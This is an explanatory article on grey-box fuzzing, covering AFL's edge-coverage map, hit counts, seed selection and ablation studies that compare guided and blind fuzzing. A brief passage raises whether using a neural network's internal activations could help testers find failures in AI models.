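# Grey-box fuzzing: using a program's internal signals without understanding the program

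## Grey-box fuzzing and the question it bears on

Fuzzing tests software by running it on very large numbers of machine-generated inputs, many of them malformed, and watching for failures. A grey-box fuzzer also records an internal signal that takes little computation to collect, usually which parts of the code each input reached, and uses it to choose what to try next. Security teams apply the method mostly to code that reads data from untrusted sources, such as image decoders and network software. Grey-box fuzzing has found tens of thousands of bugs, although neither the fuzzer nor, in many cases, the person running it understands the program under test.

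*The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018), a survey of the field, defines fuzzing as running a program on inputs from a space that "protrudes" from the space of expected inputs. The inputs need not be random, and most of them may be valid, as long as some are inputs the programmer did not plan for.

### A small parser

An example program reads picture files in an invented format. A valid file begins with the letters P and X, the third byte gives the number of pixels in a row, and the pixels follow. The program consists of basic blocks, which are stretches of code that always run from start to end without branching. A jump from one block to another is called an edge.

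| Block | What the code does | Where it goes next |
|---|---|---|
| A | Compares the first byte with P | B if they match, F if not |
| B | Compares the second byte with X | C if they match, F if not |
| C | Reads the third byte as the row length | D, or E if the length is zero |
| D | Copies one pixel into a store with 64 places | D again until the row is complete, then E |
| E | Reports success and stops | |
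| F | Reports "not a picture" and stops | |

This parser has a bug. A byte can hold any number up to 255, the store has 64 places, and no block compares the two. A file with a row length of 108 makes block D write past the end of the store, into memory that belongs to something else. (If the file runs out of pixels early, D copies zeros.)

Suppose each input is one file, and the tester starts with a text file that contains only the word "hello". That file is a seed, an input the fuzzer keeps as a starting point for new ones, and the collection of seeds is the corpus. A mutation is a small, usually random change to a seed, such as replacing one byte or deleting a few. A harness, the short program that feeds fuzzer inputs to the code under test, passes each changed file to the parser. The oracle is whatever determines that a run has gone wrong. The simplest oracle is a crash, when the operating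 system stops the program for touching memory it isn't allowed to access. Writing a few bytes past the end of a buffer often causes no crash, so testers also compile in sanitizers, run-time checks that stop the program when such an error occurs.

### Black, grey and white boxes

Manès and colleagues classify fuzzers by how much of a run each one observes. A black-box fuzzer generates test inputs while observing only the program's outward behaviour. It can't distinguish the file "hello" from the file "Pello", because the parser returns "not a picture" for both. If it writes random bytes, it will get past the two opening letters about once in 65,536 files.

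A grey-box fuzzer works with instrumentation, small pieces of code or hardware tracing that record what a program does as it runs. The record for "hello" contains one edge, from A to F. The record for "Pello" contains the edge from A to B, which no earlier file took, so the fuzzer keeps "Pello" as a new seed and mutates it, eventually producing "PXllo". The letter l stands for the number 108 in the usual character code, so the parser overruns its store. If every mutation replaces one of the five bytes, picked at random, with a random value, each of the two steps succeeds about once in 1,280 tries, and a few thousand runs are enough. With a four-letter opening, random bytes would need some 4.3 billion files on average, while the fuzzer that keeps partial successes needs four steps, each taking about as many tries as before. This depends on the parser checking one letter at a time. If it compared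 all four at once, there would be no intermediate edge to record.

A white-box fuzzer generates test inputs by analysing what the program's code means. For the parser, it would treat the bytes of the file as unknowns, collect the conditions along a path ("byte one equals P", "byte two equals X") and pass them to a constraint solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of conditions. The solver would return a file that begins with PX on the first attempt. Manès and colleagues trace the term to Patrice Godefroid in 2007 and note that each run typically takes much more computation than in black-box fuzzing. Grey-box fuzzers accept approximate information in exchange for speed. The borders between these categories are not sharp, and Manès and colleagues had to use their own judgement to place some tools in their survey.

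Knowing the input format is different from having access to the program's internals. Manès and colleagues class the fuzzers funfuzz and Peach as black-box, even though both build their inputs from a description of the format, because neither uses information from inside the program. Google's *Coverage guided vs blackbox fuzzing* recommends grey-box fuzzing for code that is self-contained, gives the same result each time for the same input, and can run at least dozens of times a second. It suggests black-box fuzzing for programs that are large or slow, or whose behaviour varies from run to run.

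### From line noise to continuous fuzzing

The word "fuzzing" comes from a project that Barton Miller gave a graduate class in operating systems at the University of Wisconsin in the fall of 1988. One of the researchers had logged in from home over a telephone line during a storm, and the rain added stray characters to the commands. To the group's surprise, these characters crashed standard programs. Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) investigated this in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, published in a journal in December 1990. They wrote a program called fuzz that produced streams of random characters, and fed these to 88 utilities across seven versions of the Unix operating system. On the six versions they tested at any length, between 24.5% and 33.3% of the utilities crashed or hung. Their oracle was coarse, since it passed any program that ended normally, whatever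 the program had printed.

Miller later described the reviewers as "hostile and insulting". But plain random input still finds bugs, and any cleverer method has to beat it. Miller, Zhang and Heymann (2021), in *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing*, repeated the tests with updated tools and the same oracle, and made 9 of 74 utilities fail on Linux, 12 of 76 on MacOS and 15 of 78 on FreeBSD. Random input has limits, though. The same paper reports that when Miller's group tested programs with windows and menus in 1995, most of the unstructured messages never got past the code that checks messages on arrival.

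Several people tried coverage as a remedy in 2007. Coverage is the set or share of a program's blocks or edges that the inputs so far have reached. Michał Zalewski, who later wrote the best-known grey-box fuzzer, describes these attempts in AFL++'s *Historical Notes*. Tavis Ormandy measured which blocks each file in a large collection reached, picked out the most useful files, and used them as seeds for ordinary fuzzing. Jared DeMott presented a fuzzer that bred inputs to try to get a single file that reached as much code as possible. Zalewski's first attempt, Bunny, also dates from that year.

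Zalewski released American Fuzzy Lop, or AFL, in November 2013. It kept every input that made the program do something new, instead of searching for one best file. On his page for the tool, *American fuzzy lop*, he lists bugs in more than a hundred programs, including Firefox, OpenSSL and PHP, and credits other users with much of the work. *Pulling JPEGs out of thin air* (2014) describes a demonstration he ran a year after the release. He gave AFL a text file containing the word "hello" and a target program that accepts only JPEG images. AFL eventually produced valid JPEG files without having any description of the format, though Gutmann (2016) notes that they were not necessarily pictures of anything. This was one run on one decoder.

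The LLVM compiler project soon had its own grey-box fuzzer, libFuzzer, closely inspired by AFL. It calls the code under test repeatedly as a function within one process, so it doesn't have to restart the program for each input. AFL no longer receives updates, but volunteers maintain an extended version called AFL++.

In December 2016 Google launched OSS-Fuzz, a free service that runs these tools on open-source software around the clock. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. Developers upload build instructions and harnesses for their project. The service rebuilds the project regularly, fuzzes it for about ten minutes a day by default, and files a private report when something crashes. The report becomes public after 90 days or once the developers have fixed the bug. The study examined about 1.12 million sessions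 from 878 projects and found that many of the bugs were already in the code when the project joined, so early sessions found a lot of them.

Chang, Arya and colleagues (2017) reported in *OSS-Fuzz* that after five months the service had 47 projects, more than 1,000 bugs found and 10 trillion test inputs a day. The latest official totals on Google's *OSS-Fuzz* project page, as of May 2025, are over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs found and fixed across 1,000 projects. These figures measure the whole service, including its sanitizers and computing power that few testers could afford. They do not show how many of the bugs the same machines would have found with random input alone.

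### What "without comprehension" means

The phrase has a narrow sense here. While testing the parser, the fuzzer keeps a list of the edges that earlier files took. After each run, it compares the new record with the list and saves the file if the record contains an edge that isn't on it. The edge from A to B is a number in a table, and nothing in the fuzzer connects that number with the letter P or with pictures. If the edges were renumbered before the start, the same files would still count as new. Most files that take a new edge are harmless, and the oracle picks out the failures.

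Zalewski describes this as a design choice, writing in AFL++'s *Technical Details* that AFL generally does not reason about how a particular change to the input relates to the state of the program. He allows one small exception, which is that AFL may skip a region of a file for the rest of its first, orderly round of changes if changing that region leaves the record exactly as it was. Even then, AFL only compares two records and does not work out why the region does not matter.

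With Bunny, Zalewski had tried to work out how individual bits of the input affected the program's internal state. The result was complicated and brittle, and it needed an adjustment or two for nearly every new program. It also did not do much better than brute force, so he gave it up. He argues that gains in precision can be outweighed by lost speed, because instrumentation that makes each run ten times likelier to find a bug but a hundred times slower finds a tenth as many bugs per hour. He had a tool of his own to defend, and his account falls well short of a controlled comparison. He also claims less for instrumentation than AFL's reputation might suggest, describing it as one part of the toolkit and far from the most important.

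People still contribute a good deal of understanding, mostly before the search begins. Whoever writes the harness has to know which function to call and what counts as a fair test of it. One harness for a JPEG decoder, in Pigweed's code repository, accepts an optional limit on the image's width and height, and takes over the decoder's error handling so that a rejected image ends only one test instead of the whole session. Both decisions require some knowledge of how image decoders behave. Choosing seeds also adds knowledge, since a tester who starts from real photographs gives the fuzzer a format that it would otherwise have to stumble upon, as it did in the "hello" experiment. Testers can also supply a dictionary of the format's keywords, or a generator, which is a program that builds inputs according to the format's rules.

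Language models now do some of this work. According to Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024), fuzzing with harnesses that AI had written or improved uncovered 26 new vulnerabilities, including one in OpenSSL, the library that secures much of the internet's traffic. In *From Finding to Fixing*, Kilian and Ingram (2026) describe an AI agent called CodeMender that receives the details of a crash, looks for its cause and drafts a repair. They argue that fuzzing is still worth using alongside AI agents that read source code for flaws, because such agents raise many false alarms and cost too much to run continuously on large projects, while almost every report from OSS-Fuzz is a real bug. Google operates both OSS-Fuzz and CodeMender, so it has a stake in this argument, but a low rate of false alarms is what one would expect from a method that reports only failures it has caused.

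### The question for AI models

Researchers have mostly used two approaches to find out whether an AI model will misbehave. Behavioural testing judges the model only by its outputs, while mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a neural network's outputs by the computations inside it. A neural network, like a program, also produces internal records that take little computation to collect, such as its activations, the numbers that its units output for a given input. Grey-box fuzzing is a precedent for using such records to guide a search without first explaining them. The question is whether similar access would help testers find failures in AI models that they would miss by looking at outputs alone.

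## Recording the code an input runs and searching on the record

AFL stores its record of a run in a coverage map, a table of 65,536 one-byte cells that the fuzzer shares in memory with the program under test. Each time the run takes an edge, instrumentation adds one to a cell. Zalewski explains the scheme in AFL++'s *Technical “whitepaper” for afl-fuzz*, which describes the original AFL. Later fuzzers have replaced parts of the map but search in much the same way.

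### From an edge to a cell

When the tester compiles the program, AFL gives each basic block a random number. Each time a block runs, the added code XORs the block's number with a number that the previous block left in memory. The result is the address of a cell, and the code adds one to that cell. It then halves the block's own number, dropping any remainder, and stores the result for the next block.

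XOR compares two binary numbers digit by digit and writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. Suppose block A of the picture parser has the number 12 (1100 in binary) and block B has the number 7 (0111). After A runs, it stores half its number, 6 (0110). B then XORs its own 7 with this 6, and because 0111 and 0110 differ only in the last digit, the edge from A to B lands in cell 1. A jump from B to A XORs 12 (1100) with half of 7, rounded down to 3 (0011), which gives 1111, or cell 15.

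Without the shift, both jumps would land in cell 11, since XOR gives the same result in either order. Every one-block loop in the program, such as block D jumping back to itself for each further pixel, would also share cell 0, because any number XORed with itself is zero.

Because the block numbers are random, separately compiled pieces of a large program need no common numbering, and the edges spread evenly over the map. Zalewski records edges because a list of blocks can't distinguish a run that goes A, B, C, D, E from one that goes A, B, D, C, E. He argues that security bugs come more often from an unexpected transition than from merely reaching a new block.

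### How often an edge runs

At the end of a run, each cell holds its edge's hit count, the number of times the run took that edge. AFL sorts hit counts into eight ranges: 1, 2, 3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31, 32–127, and 128 or more. It treats a move to a new range as new behaviour and ignores changes within a range. There are eight ranges partly because a byte has eight bits, so AFL can use one bit for each range and check several cells with a single instruction.

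In the picture parser, a row of three pixels takes the edge from D to D twice and a row of four takes it three times, so AFL can tell them apart. For rows of 50, 60 and 65 pixels, the counts all fall in the same range, although 65 is the shortest row that overruns the 64-place store. The hit counts therefore help the fuzzer reach long rows, but nothing in the record marks the length where the bug begins.

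A one-byte counter returns to zero on the 256th hit. If the run ends with the counter at zero, the edge looks as if it never ran. AFL++ avoids this by moving the counter from 255 straight to 1. AFL++'s *Fast LLVM-based instrumentation for afl-fuzz* reports that this takes one extra instruction per edge and gives a very small gain. It also reports that counters that stop at their maximum were worse at finding new paths.

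Hit counts don't help on every program. *Dissecting American Fuzzy Lop*, by Fioraldi, Mantovani and colleagues, compared AFL with a copy that recorded only whether each edge had run. Each version found more bugs than the other on some programs, and the paper recommends including a copy without hit counts when running several fuzzers side by side.

### When two edges share a cell

Random numbers sometimes send two edges to the same cell. Zalewski's table gives the share of edges that land in a cell another edge has already taken:

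| Edges in the program | Share that collide | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.75% | giflib (GIF images) |
| 2,000 | 1.5% | zlib (compression), tar |
| 5,000 | 3.5% | libpng (PNG images) |
| 10,000 | 7% | libxml (XML documents) |
| 20,000 | 14% | sqlite (database) |
| 50,000 | 30% | |

A collision can make the fuzzer discard a useful input, because a new edge looks old if it shares a cell with an edge already seen and the cell's hit count falls in a range already recorded. Zalewski accepted this because a 64-kilobyte map fits in the processor's fast memory, where the fuzzer can read it in microseconds, and most of his targets had between 2,000 and 10,000 branch points. AFL++'s developers consider the problem underestimated. Their *README.lto.md* puts the average target at 10,000 to 50,000 instrumented blocks, which implies between 750 and 18,000 collisions. The two estimates agree fairly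 well on the arithmetic and differ mainly on the size of a typical program.

By default, current AFL++ gives each edge its own cell, as does the instrumentation that libFuzzer uses. The compiler first inserts an extra block on any edge that a record of the original blocks could not identify. In the parser, for example, both A and B can jump to F, so a record that F ran does not show which of them came before it. An extra block on each of those two edges lets the record show which edge the program took. The compiler can then number the blocks consecutively. AFL++ also fits the size of the map to the program, and its *Changelog* gives the current limit as 4 billion edges.

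This method misses jumps whose destination the program computes only as it runs, since the compiler can't place a block on them in advance. Fioraldi and colleagues point out that AFL's older method records these jumps, because it combines the two block numbers during the run.

### The search loop

The fuzzer also keeps a global map, which marks every cell and hit-count range that any earlier run has reached. It then repeats these steps until the tester stops it:

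1. Pick a seed from the corpus.
2. Trim the seed to a shorter file that produces the same record.
3. Make many mutated copies of it.
4. Run each copy and compare its record with the global map.
5. Add the copy to the corpus if the record contains something new, and discard it otherwise. Store any input that crashes the program separately.

*Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing*, a paper from March 2026, *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (2026), presents essentially this loop as the standard algorithm.

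Trimming removes stretches of the file one at a time and keeps each cut that leaves the record unchanged. In a picture file, it would remove any bytes after the end of the row, because the parser never reads them. Zalewski reports that trimming shortens files by 5% to 20% on average. Shorter files run faster, and a random change to a short file is more likely to hit a byte that matters.

AFL first works through the file in order, flipping bits, adding and subtracting small numbers, and writing in values that often cause trouble, such as zero and the largest possible integer. It then makes random changes, stacking between 2 and 128 of them on one copy. AFL may also splice two seeds, joining part of one to part of the other. AFL++ leaves splicing off by default because research found it counterproductive, but turns it on after two passes through the corpus without a find. *On Interaction Effects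 in Greybox Fuzzing* (2025) puts the number of mutated copies per turn at 16 to many thousands.

AFL stops any run that takes more than about five times as long as usual. This loses some inputs that reach new code, but Zalewski prefers to wait for a faster input that reaches the same place.

The novelty rule in step 5 keeps a file in the corpus if it was the first to take some edge, even if it reaches very little code. The fuzzer can therefore develop several incompatible kinds of file at once. When Fioraldi and colleagues made AFL keep only inputs that raised an overall coverage score, this version found fewer bugs on average, although it did best on 4 of the 25 programs.

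Zalewski reports that the corpus usually grows to between 1,000 and 10,000 files, most of them kept only for their hit counts. AFL therefore selects a smaller set of favoured seeds. For each edge, it finds the seed with the lowest product of running time and file size. It then goes through the edges, and if the set does not yet cover an edge, it adds the seed found for that edge and marks every edge that seed takes as covered. The set is usually five to ten times smaller than the corpus.

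The other seeds stay in the corpus but are seldom mutated. AFL skips them 99% of the time while there are favoured seeds it has not yet mutated. Otherwise it skips 95% of those it has mutated before and 75% of those it hasn't. *PrescientFuzz* (2024) describes a similar selection in AFL++ and in LibAFL, a library for building fuzzers. Other ways to divide effort among seeds have since become a research topic.

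### Paths that the novelty rule ignores

Two runs can follow different paths through a program without either containing an edge the other lacks. Zalewski gives three runs of an imaginary program, whose blocks are unrelated to those of the picture parser:

- Run 1: A, B, C, D, E
- Run 2: A, B, C, A, E
- Run 3: A, B, C, A, B, C, A, B, C, D, E

Run 2 is new because it jumps from C to A and from A to E. Run 3 follows a very different path from both, but all of its edges have already appeared, so a fuzzer that checked only for new edges would discard it. AFL would keep this particular run because it also uses hit counts, and Run 3 takes the edge from A to B three times, while the earlier runs took it once.

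Hit counts do not help when an input is new only in how it combines familiar features. Suppose an image decoder handles compression and colour in separate stretches of code. One earlier file was compressed and grey, and another was uncompressed and in colour. A file that is both compressed and in colour may take only familiar edges, the usual number of times, in which case AFL will discard it.

The rule ignores combinations because their number grows so quickly. A program that makes 20 independent yes-or-no decisions has 40 outcomes to record but 1,048,576 possible paths. A fuzzer that kept one file for each path would fill its corpus with near-duplicates, and it would have to compare whole sequences of blocks instead of running a short loop over the map. AFL runs every file before discarding it, so it will still catch a crash on an ignored path, and it loses only the chance to use the discarded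 file as a starting point.

### Making each run cheaper

Most mutated files reach no new code, so the fuzzer has to run a great many of them. AFL++'s *The afl-fuzz approach* recommends more than 500 runs a second and warns that a job running below 100 a second will probably take very long.

Starting a program is often slower than testing one small file. The operating system has to load it, connect it to its libraries and prepare its memory. AFL's fork server does this once, stops the program before it reads any input, and makes a copy of the waiting process for each new file. The copy shares the original's memory until one of them changes it, so copying is fast. Zalewski puts the speedup at 1.5 to 2 times for fast programs and more than 10 times for some programs if the tester moves the stopping point past a slow start-up routine.

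Persistent mode passes many inputs to one process in a loop, much as libFuzzer does. It can make fast programs run at least five times faster than the fork server alone. According to the AFL++ feature list, it works only if the function under test keeps no state between calls, leaks no memory and does not exit. If one input changes how the program handles the next, the same file can produce different records, and the fuzzer may keep files that seemed new only because of an earlier input.

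### How partial successes shorten a search

Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury (2017), in *Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain*, use a very small program to show how much the corpus can shorten the search. The program reads four characters and crashes only on "bad!". It checks the characters in order and moves on to the next only if the current one is correct, so each correct character leads to a new edge.

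As with a four-letter file opening, writing random characters would take about 4.3 billion tries on average.

Now suppose the fuzzer starts with "xxxx" and makes each new input by replacing one randomly chosen character with a random value. It picks the correct position with a chance of 1 in 4 and the correct value with a chance of 1 in 256, so one mutation of the newest seed succeeds with a chance of 1 in 1,024. But the older seeds remain in the corpus, and no single change to one of them can reach the next test. If the fuzzer picks all seeds equally often, the tries add up as follows:

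| Newest seed | Seeds in the corpus | Average tries for the next character |
|---|---|---|
| xxxx | 1 | 1,024 |
| bxxx | 2 | 2,048 |
| baxx | 3 | 3,072 |
| badx | 4 | 4,096 |

The total is 10,240 runs. At 1,000 runs a second, that takes about ten seconds, while random generation would take about 50 days. Böhme (2023) gives the same comparison in a talk, rounding the total to 10,000. A fuzzer that always picked the newest seed would need only 4,096 runs.

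The gap widens quickly as the word gets longer. For a word of n characters, each mutation of the newest seed has a 1 in 256n chance of succeeding, and finding the whole word with feedback takes an average of 256n × n(n + 1)/2 tries. For eight characters, that is 73,728 tries, compared with about 18 billion billion without feedback.

These figures assume that the starting seed has the right length and no correct characters, that every mutation changes exactly one character, and that the fuzzer picks seeds evenly. AFL does not work exactly this way, since it stacks several changes and favours some seeds over others. The calculation therefore shows how the amount of work grows, but does not predict AFL's running time.

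As with the picture parser, the advantage disappears if the program compares all the characters in a single step. *Learning Inputs in Greybox Fuzzing* (2018) reports such a case. AFL ran a small function with five possible paths for 12 hours and generated about 311 million inputs. It found four paths but never the fifth, which is reached only through a check that very few values pass. Some newer fuzzers also record how close such a comparison came to succeeding.

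### JPEG files from "hello"

*Pulling JPEGs out of thin air* shows partial successes of the same kind. Zalewski started AFL with only the text "hello", which the JPEG decoder rejected because a JPEG file must begin with the bytes 255 and 216. Within about a millisecond, AFL's orderly pass had changed the first byte to 255. The decoder still rejected the file, but it had run slightly different code, so AFL kept the file as a seed.

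A random change to that seed soon put 216 in the second position. The decoder now accepted the start of the file but reported that the file ended too early and contained no image. Over several hundred generations of seeds and several hundred million runs, the error messages came from later and later stages of decoding. One reported a missing quantization table, which a decoder needs to restore a JPEG file's compressed values.

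After about six hours on an eight-core computer, AFL produced its first image, a blank grey strip 3 pixels wide and 784 pixels tall. It used this file as a seed too and quickly produced more varied images.

AFL needed no description of JPEG because the decoder's checks already served as one. Each time a file passed another check, the decoder ran code that no earlier file had reached, so AFL kept the file under its novelty rule. Zalewski expected less success with PNG images and with all but the simplest HTML pages, because the programs that read them compare longer strings in one step.

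## Testing whether the feedback helps

The "bad!" calculation and the JPEG demonstration show that feedback can shorten a search. To measure how much it helps on ordinary programs, testers use an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to see what it contributes. They run the same fuzzer with and without the coverage signal, keeping the mutations, starting seeds and machine time the same.

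### What to keep equal

*FuzzBox* (2025), on a fuzzer for embedded devices, describes an experiment in which both arms recorded coverage but only one used it to choose inputs. This isolates the effect of the signal better than comparing AFL with an unrelated black-box tool, which would also differ in how it changes files and how fast it runs them. However, recording coverage slows the blind fuzzer without helping it, which makes the guided one look better. To account for the time spent recording coverage, a tester can run the blind fuzzer at full speed, save its inputs, and replay them later to measure their coverage.

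The choice of budget matters for the same reason. *Fuzz'EMup* (2026) guides its search by a chip's electromagnetic emissions and plots coverage against the number of inputs. This shows whether using the signal leads to better inputs, but not whether the tester gets results sooner. *POZZER* (2026), which reads a chip's power consumption, gives both arms the same amount of time, so any delay from processing the signal counts against the guided arm.

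Fuzzing is random, so a single run is weak evidence that feedback helps. The usual check is the Mann-Whitney U test, which ranks the guided and blind runs together and calculates how often chance alone would separate the ranks at least as much. With three runs of each kind, the two-sided p-value can't fall below 0.10, even if every guided run beats every blind one, so it can't reach the customary threshold of 0.05. With five runs of each kind, the minimum is about 0.008.

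A significant difference can still be tiny, so careful studies also report an effect size. The usual one, A12, is the chance that a randomly chosen run from one arm beats a randomly chosen run from the other, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 means no difference. *POZZER* ran five 12-hour sessions per target and reports both significance and effect size. Guidance did better on 26 of 30 combinations of program and hardware, and the difference in coverage was significant in 25.

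*SoK* (2024) examined how 150 fuzzing papers published between 2018 and 2023 tested their tools, and found that they often disregarded existing guidelines.

### Zalewski's test on GNU patch

Zalewski ran an early comparison of this kind on GNU patch, a program that reads a list of changes, called a diff, and applies them to a file. It accepts diffs in several formats. He started from a dummy text file and changed only what the fuzzer used to decide which files to keep. AFL++'s copy of his notes gives these results:

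| Signal used to keep files | Blocks reached | Edges reached | Best file produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Starting file only) | 156 | 163 | |
| None, one round | 182 | 205 | First 2 bytes of an RCS diff |
| None, longer run | 228 | 265 | First 4 bytes of a context diff |
| Blocks | 855 | 1,130 | Almost valid RCS diff |
| Edges | 1,452 | 2,070 | Context diff with one chunk |
| Edges and hit counts (AFL) | 1,765 | 2,597 | Context diff with four chunks |

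The longer blind run is the fair comparison. The guided fuzzers had growing collections of seeds, so Zalewski let the blind fuzzer repeat its work for a comparable number of cycles. The blind fuzzer added 102 edges to the initial 163, while AFL with its full signal added 2,434, about 24 times as many. The last column helps explain the gap, because only the guided fuzzers could save a partly correct diff and build on it.

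In a second experiment, Zalewski started from a valid diff and removed AFL's random changes, leaving only orderly ones such as flipping each bit in turn:

| Signal used to keep files | Blocks reached | Edges reached | Distinct crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Starting file only) | 624 | 717 | |
| None | 1,101 | 1,409 | 0 |
| Blocks | 1,255 | 1,649 | 0 |
| Edges | 1,259 | 1,734 | 0 |
| Edges and hit counts (AFL) | 1,452 | 2,040 | 1 |

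Here AFL's signal added 1,323 edges and blind fuzzing added 692, so the advantage shrank from 24 times to a little under two. This is probably because the valid diff already passes the early checks that guided fuzzing had to get past one at a time in the first experiment. Blind fuzzing from the valid diff even reached more edges than block-guided fuzzing had reached from the text file. But Zalewski changed both the seed and the mutations, so we can't tell from the tables how much each contributed to the difference.

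Both experiments used a single program, and the person who ran them had written the tool. The tables give one figure per strategy, without showing how much it would vary between runs. A 24-fold gap is unlikely to be luck, but the difference between 1,649 and 1,734 edges might be. Almost all of the evidence is coverage, which the guided fuzzers were built to increase, and the only bug in either table is one crash.

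### Keeping new inputs or keeping the best ones

Zalewski adds that some earlier fuzzers kept a single file and tried to raise its coverage, which in his tests worked barely better than blind fuzzing. If so, the benefit of a coverage signal depends heavily on how the fuzzer uses it. Fioraldi, Mantovani and colleagues tested this on a much larger scale in *Registered Report*, the April 2022 workshop version of *Dissecting American Fuzzy Lop*.

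The researchers replaced one feature of AFL at a time. In this experiment, they compared three versions: ordinary AFL, which keeps any input that shows something new; a version that kept an input only if it raised an overall coverage score; and a version that used both rules. The score rose with the number of code blocks the program ran on an input and, more slowly, with how often it ran them. They borrowed the score from VUzzer, an earlier fuzzer, but left out VUzzer's advance analysis of the program.

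Each version ran for 23 hours on each of 25 programs known to contain bugs, and the plan called for 20 repeats. The experiment ran on FuzzBench, a benchmarking service for fuzzers. For each program, FuzzBench takes the median number of bugs that each version found and expresses it as a percentage of the best version's median. The average of these percentages is the version's score. FuzzBench's *fitness report* also lists the distinct bugs found across all runs:

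| Rule for keeping inputs | Average score | Distinct bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty (AFL) | 83.32 | 179 |
| Novelty and maximisation | 83.08 | 180 |
| Maximisation only | 70.17 | 147 |

Maximisation does badly because it discards promising files that score low. Suppose a decoder accepts two picture formats, and the best file so far is in the first format and makes the decoder run 900 blocks. A mutation gives a copy of that file the opening bytes of the second format. The decoder runs 60 blocks, 20 of them new, and then rejects the file. AFL keeps the file and can mutate it further to explore the second format. A fuzzer that only maximises the score discards it, because 60 is less than 900. That fuzzer could move to the second format only if a single mutation produced a file that ran more than 900 blocks, so its corpus fills up with variants of one good file. The combined version avoids this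 problem because it also keeps every file that AFL would keep. It performed almost exactly like AFL.

The bug totals show a similar gap, but they depend heavily on one program. No version found any bugs in six of the 25 programs, while the Arrow library's reader for Parquet data files accounted for about half of each total. FuzzBench also has data from only 13 of AFL's 20 runs on that reader. Without Arrow, the totals are 94 for AFL, 92 for the combined version and 72 for maximisation alone.

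### More bugs from less coverage

On the four programs where maximisation alone did best, its lead was statistically significant. The largest difference was on a test that executes PHP scripts, where it found an average of 2.25 bugs per run, compared with 0.20 for AFL. It reached much less code there, with final coverage averaging 135,639 on FuzzBench's measure, against 173,433 for AFL, and its coverage hardly varied between runs.

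Fioraldi and colleagues found that the files this version saved covered the same regions as the starting files. Its coverage signal therefore had almost no effect, and it behaved like a black-box fuzzer that keeps mutating the seeds it was given. Their explanation is that the PHP bugs lay in code the seeds already reached, behind conditions that took many attempts to satisfy. AFL spent its time on newly discovered parts of a very large program, which left less time for the code around the bugs.

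Maximisation alone also found more bugs per run than AFL but reached less code on the other three programs: the Grok image decoder, the OpenH264 video decoder and a second PHP test. Judging by coverage alone would have wrongly favoured AFL on these programs. This is a reason to count bugs where possible, as Fioraldi and colleagues did, even though bugs are rare and bug counts are noisier than coverage measurements.

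The workshop paper reported two of nine planned experiments, this one and the test of hit counts. A journal article in December 2022 covered all nine. Fioraldi and colleagues released the modified code and the results in a companion report, so others can rerun the comparisons.

### Databases, compilers and batches

Later studies switched the signal off in very different kinds of fuzzer. Liang and Hu (2025), in *Parser Knows Best*, tested five databases with ParserFuzz, a tool that writes queries using the grammar rules in each database's own source files. When a statement reaches new code, ParserFuzz saves its structure. Each later statement has a 50% chance of being a mutation of a saved one. ParserFuzz detects a bug when the database crashes or fails an internal check.

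In 24-hour tests, ParserFuzz found 19 bugs with coverage feedback and 6 without. The difference was largest on CockroachDB, where it found six bugs with feedback and none without. Both versions used the same grammar, so they could in principle generate the same statements. Liang and Hu say the feedback helped by collecting unusual features in the corpus, where later mutations could combine them. One MySQL bug from their longer tests requires such a combination. It appears when one query creates a temporary table whose index mixes an ordinary column with a calculated expression, and a second query then tries to display the index.

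The comparison has two weaknesses. Liang and Hu repeated each test only three times, too few for a rank test on any one database to reach significance. Turning off the feedback also turned off the mutation of saved statements, because ParserFuzz then wrote every statement from scratch. A stricter control would have saved statements at random and mutated those.

*FunFuzz* (2026) applies feedback to compiler tests written by a language model. Over runs of 30,000 test programs, a score for newly covered lines increased coverage by 25,933 lines on the G++ compiler and 47,888 on Clang. Rewarding test programs that failed to compile also increased coverage on G++, but reduced it by 31,902 lines on GCC, so feedback can do harm if it rewards the wrong thing. *SoK* (Abarajithan, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 52 fuzzers for computer hardware, warns that a fuzzer may make measurable progress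 on a signal unrelated to the tester's goal without ever producing an input that exposes a failure.

A signal can also fail because the fuzzer can't attribute it to a particular input. *Batch Me If You Can* (2026) tests software that checks certificates for internet routing. Each run is slow to set up, so the fuzzer sends many certificates in one batch. When the fuzzer credited individual certificates, it reached about 27% more coverage after 1,000 runs with coverage guidance than without it. When it rated each batch as a whole, the gain fell to 2%. Most batches contained a few useful certificates and many useless ones, so rating them together marked them all as good.

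*FuzzBox* compared guided and blind fuzzers on bugs planted near the start of a program and on others planted deeper in its logic. The guided fuzzer consistently did better on the deep bugs, but the blind fuzzer did better in one of the shallow cases. Guidance may also add little when a generator already builds well-formed inputs. *Fuzzing with Agents?* (2026) found no significant gain from guidance on any of its benchmarks when AI agents wrote the generators.

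### What the signal may cost

Zalewski argues that precise instrumentation can slow a fuzzer down more than it helps. If the signal makes each run k times slower, it has to reduce the number of runs needed by more than a factor of k. Suppose a blind fuzzer makes 1,000 runs a second and needs a million runs to find a bug, which takes about 17 minutes. If the signal cuts the speed to 250 runs a second, k is 4, and the guided fuzzer finds the bug sooner only if it needs fewer than 250,000 runs.

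How much slowdown is acceptable depends heavily on how many partial successes the signal can reward. The formula for finding a word one character at a time gives the following limits, under the same simplifying assumptions as before:

| Characters to match | Average random tries | Average tries with feedback | Slowdown at which the two break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 256 | None |
| 2 | 65,536 | 1,536 | 43 times |
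| 3 | 16.8 million | 4,608 | 3,641 times |
| 4 | 4.3 billion | 10,240 | 419,430 times |

With a single character to guess, there is no partial success to save, so any slowdown from collecting feedback is a loss, but with four, almost any signal would save more time than it takes to collect. Few real programs are so regular, but the table suggests why a blind fuzzer can beat a guided one on an easy bug and have no realistic chance of finding a deep one.

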